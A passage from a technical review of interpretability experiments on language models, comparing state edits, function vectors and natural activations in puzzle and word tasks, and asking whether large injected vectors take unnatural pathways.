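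The edit takes place at layer 12, on the token where the model has just written the current hidden bit. It moves the residual stream from the actual state $s$ towards $\tilde s$, which has the same position and the opposite bit:

$$h' = h + \Pi\,(\mu_{\tilde s} - \mu_s).$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average residual stream at that token when the puzzle is in state $s$, and $\Pi$ keeps only 16 directions that separate the two values of the bit. The written text stays the same. If the later layers treat the edited value as the current state, the model should apply the next move $m$ to $\tilde s$ and write the hidden bit of $m(\tilde s)$ instead of that of $m(s)$.

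It did so in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the 16, led to that answer only about 2% of the time. Models that had learned to give only the final answer stayed at chance. A Mistral 7B model that learned to write the running state reached 93% and 94%.

The edit might have produced these figures by pushing the model directly towards the other answer rather than by changing the state. In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, using pairs of moves that lead to different bits. The model's answer matched the move in the prompt more often than it matched the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$. With only two possible bits, that is about 79% against 21% for $Q_8$, and 84% against 16% for $D_8$.

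A constant shift of the logits could not do this. In these puzzles, flipping the current bit always flips the next bit, so the same edit has to change the answer from 1 to 0 for some moves and from 0 to 1 for others.

In a further control, the injected activation came from a real occurrence of $\tilde s$ in another sequence, where the next move had led to the opposite bit. The model still answered according to the move in its own prompt in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$, so the injected activation supplied a state to compute from rather than a ready-made answer.

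The result depends on training that gave the state a fixed place in the text. It shows what a state-like readout looks like, but it doesn't show that ordinary models read task vectors the same way.

### A function vector in the same puzzle

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the $Q_8$ model from the mean outputs of five attention heads. When they multiplied it by eight and added it at the same token and layer, the model produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases. But the vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.254. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the edit's 16 directions, so they conclude that it did not write directly to the same internal state.

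The overlap may still matter. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions, while the function vector had at least 5.7%. The length ratio times the cosine is about 0.56, so the function vector contained roughly half of the state edit plus a much larger component in other directions. A single direction was enough for the full effect of the edit in $Q_8$, so half an edit could explain part of the function vector's success. Injecting the function vector with that half removed would test this.

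### Function vectors and natural activations

Ordinary word tasks have no known rule for updating an internal state, so Shih and colleagues asked whether a function vector recreates the activation that the model produces when examples show the task. They chose one effective setting per model. In Qwen2.5-7B, they added the past-tense vector after layer 7 of 28, and in Llama 3.1 8B, they added the English-to-Spanish vector after layer 8 of 32.

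Each query came with two prompts. One had ten correct examples, and the other had the same examples with their answers shuffled. All interventions started from the shuffled prompt. The measure is the margin

$$M = \log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{alternative}),$$

where the alternative is another answer from the same task, as "walked" might be for the query "go". Shih and colleagues divide the average gain in this margin by the gain from a reference intervention, which replaces the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt after every remaining layer. This includes the final layer, so the model's next-token output has to match its output on the correct prompt. A score of 1 therefore means that an intervention helps about as much as correct examples do.

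The table gives averages over 64 new prompts per model. In the last four rows, the added direction has the same length as the full-strength function vector.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt state, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt state, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
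| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Natural change for the same query | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the last token's states on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective function vectors had median lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which are 77 and 26 times the length of the natural change. The function vectors had almost no effect when scaled down to the natural length, and neither did the correct-prompt state at a single layer.

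### What the vectors' size and direction show

Part of the difference in length comes from how Shih and colleagues made the comparison. They multiplied the function vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. If the reported lengths include these factors, the original vectors were only about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change. A function vector is also an average output, so it includes whatever the heads write on shuffled prompts, which the natural change leaves out. The natural change is also small because the shuffled prompts already show the format and the kind of answer.

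Nadaf's vectors, taken from the larger change between prompts with and without examples, worked on most tasks at no more than five times their original length. An effective vector therefore need not be dozens of times as long as every natural change. However, results at the best strength do not show how well the vectors worked at their original length.

The vector's direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, only the vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, the English-to-Spanish vector improved past tenses at least as much as the past-tense vector did. This may be because the shuffled examples cause Qwen to produce the wrong verb, and many large disturbances at the last token weaken the examples' influence. Layer normalisation could contribute, because when the model rescales a state containing a very long added vector, everything else in the state shrinks.

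The margin also helps test whether the readout is a constant shift, the same for every query. A vector that raised all Spanish words equally would leave the margin unchanged, since the target and the alternative are both Spanish. If the vector raised some words more than others, but by the same amounts for every query, the effects would still cancel in the average as long as every answer served equally often as target and alternative. The score of 0.824 in Llama therefore suggests that the vector's effect depended on the query, but Shih and colleagues do not describe how they chose the alternatives in enough detail to be certain.

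In a separate test, they had the prompt assign the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the assignment. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the vector's effects on the difference between the first label's score and the second's under the two assignments. They split these effects into

$$S = \frac{g_0-g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0+g_1}{2}.$$

$S$ is the part of the effect that follows the label assignment, and $T$ is the part that favours the same label under both assignments. $S$ was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so on average the vectors worked against the label that the prompt defined as correct. $T$ was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama, so the effect in Qwen was mostly a fixed push towards one label. These results rule out a general "correct answer" signal, but a past-tense vector could still help a model find "went" without helping it choose an arbitrary label for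 that word.

The two main settings differ in task, layer and strength as well as model, so comparing them cannot establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama. Shih and colleagues also chose both settings because the function vectors worked well there.

### Why replacing one state worked in the earlier experiment

The failure of the one-layer replacement seems to conflict with Hendel and colleagues, who also replaced the last token's state at one layer and kept most of the accuracy, including on past tense and English to Spanish. But the two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

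| | Replacement without examples | Replacement among shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Best layer for replacing the state | Best layer for adding a function vector |
| Prompt | The query alone | Ten shuffled examples and the query |
| Source of the new state | Correct examples with a dummy query | Correct examples with the same query |
| Score | Share of correct top tokens | Gain in the margin, relative to correct examples |

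The choice of layer is probably the main reason. The function vector comes from a single head in layer 13 in Llama, and from heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen. Shih and colleagues transplanted states from layers 8 and 7, which cannot contain the output of these later heads. When the heads run, they can still attend to the shuffled answers, so their outputs may again lack the right task. The replacement could therefore fail even if the model forms and uses a single task state in the middle of the network.

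The prompt alone is a less convincing explanation, because in Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task test, the injected state determined most answers even though the prompt still contained examples of another task. The shuffled prompt does affect how much an injection can improve accuracy, though. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average state from correct prompts at layer 9, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5% on shuffled prompts but barely improved on bare queries. The added state is about as large as a whole hidden state, so adding it also differs from replacing one state with another of natural size.

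The scores also differ in what they measure. Hendel and colleagues start from a model that may have no information about what kind of word to produce, so their gain includes finding the right category. The shuffled examples already provide the category, and the margin compares two answers within it.

Repeating the replacement at every layer would test this explanation. Replacing the state at the last layer must reproduce the correct prompt's next-token output, so the effect has to rise somewhere after layer 8. If it rises soon after the heads that supply the function vector, the two results are consistent. The test should use a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues do, because a late-layer state from the same query may already contain the answer.

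### Injecting each part where the model writes it

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues sum the outputs of ten attention heads to form a function vector, which they inject at layer 9. Six of those heads are in later layers, so the layers just after layer 9 process outputs that the model would normally produce only later.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compared this method with adding each head's vector at that head's own layer. Across 72 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on queries without examples averaged 57.0% with separate vectors and 44.2% with one summed vector. The effect therefore does not require early injection, and adding the vectors where the model normally writes them works better.

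The intervention is not fully natural, because Adler and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 in Gemma's separate injections. In GPT-J they multiplied them by 2, and the heads chosen by Todd and colleagues gave 86% accuracy on antonyms, 76% on capitals and 100% on past tenses. Those tests are much closer to ordinary conditions than the Qwen and Llama tests.

### Size is an unreliable sign of an unusual route

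Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push hidden states outside their natural range. Some of these changes are harmless. If a later matrix $W$ maps a vector $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, and $v$ has no effect on that computation, whatever its length. Other changes activate pathways that the model does not use on natural inputs. An injection that does this can reliably produce past tenses while giving a false picture of how the model produces them from examples, so whether the change matters depends on what the injection is meant to show.

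*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from natural states can identify such cases. Liu and Chen gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, then checked which interventions relied on those pathways. The tasks were verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". On the pronoun task, successful interventions that depended on an added pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful ones, by two common measures of distance. The factors of 77 and 26 therefore don't show which route a function vector takes, and a vector of natural size may still rely on a pathway that ordinary prompts don't activate.

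Interventions found by gradient descent were especially likely to use the added pathways. On the pronoun task, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of one such method's successful interventions got most of their effect from the added pathways. The same risk applies to learned task vectors.

Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They restrict each later neuron's activation to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. For verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when a trained intervention had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The check can miss unusual combinations of activations that are each within their normal range, but applying it to function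 vectors would still be more informative than comparing lengths.

### Findings that do not depend on the route

If large injected vectors do take an unusual route, the evidence that their effects depend on the query, such as the results on cyclic tasks, would still stand. That evidence concerns what the model outputs, not which neurons and heads are involved. The layer sweeps would still show where an injected vector works, but not where the model starts to use a task state that it formed from examples.

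Findings from runs without an injection are safer evidence of how the model reads its own task state. Merullo and colleagues saw "Warsaw" replace "Poland" while GPT-2 Medium worked from an example, and the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues estimated describe ordinary prompts. The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced were also active in ordinary runs, but their operation swap set features to six times their usual strength, so the size of the intervention is a weakness, much as it is with the function vectors. Hendel and colleagues avoid this problem by injecting a complete natural state, although the model would not normally have that state after a bare query.

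The conclusions about particular components are the most at risk of not applying to the model's own task state. Yang and colleagues found the heads that matter by removing them while a learned vector was in place, so those heads may be specific to that vector. A learned vector injected early starts to move the state towards the labels at the same layers as examples do, which suggests some overlap in the heads involved. Removing the same heads one at a time in runs with the vector and in runs with examples, and comparing how much each removal lowers accuracy, would measure that overlap directly.
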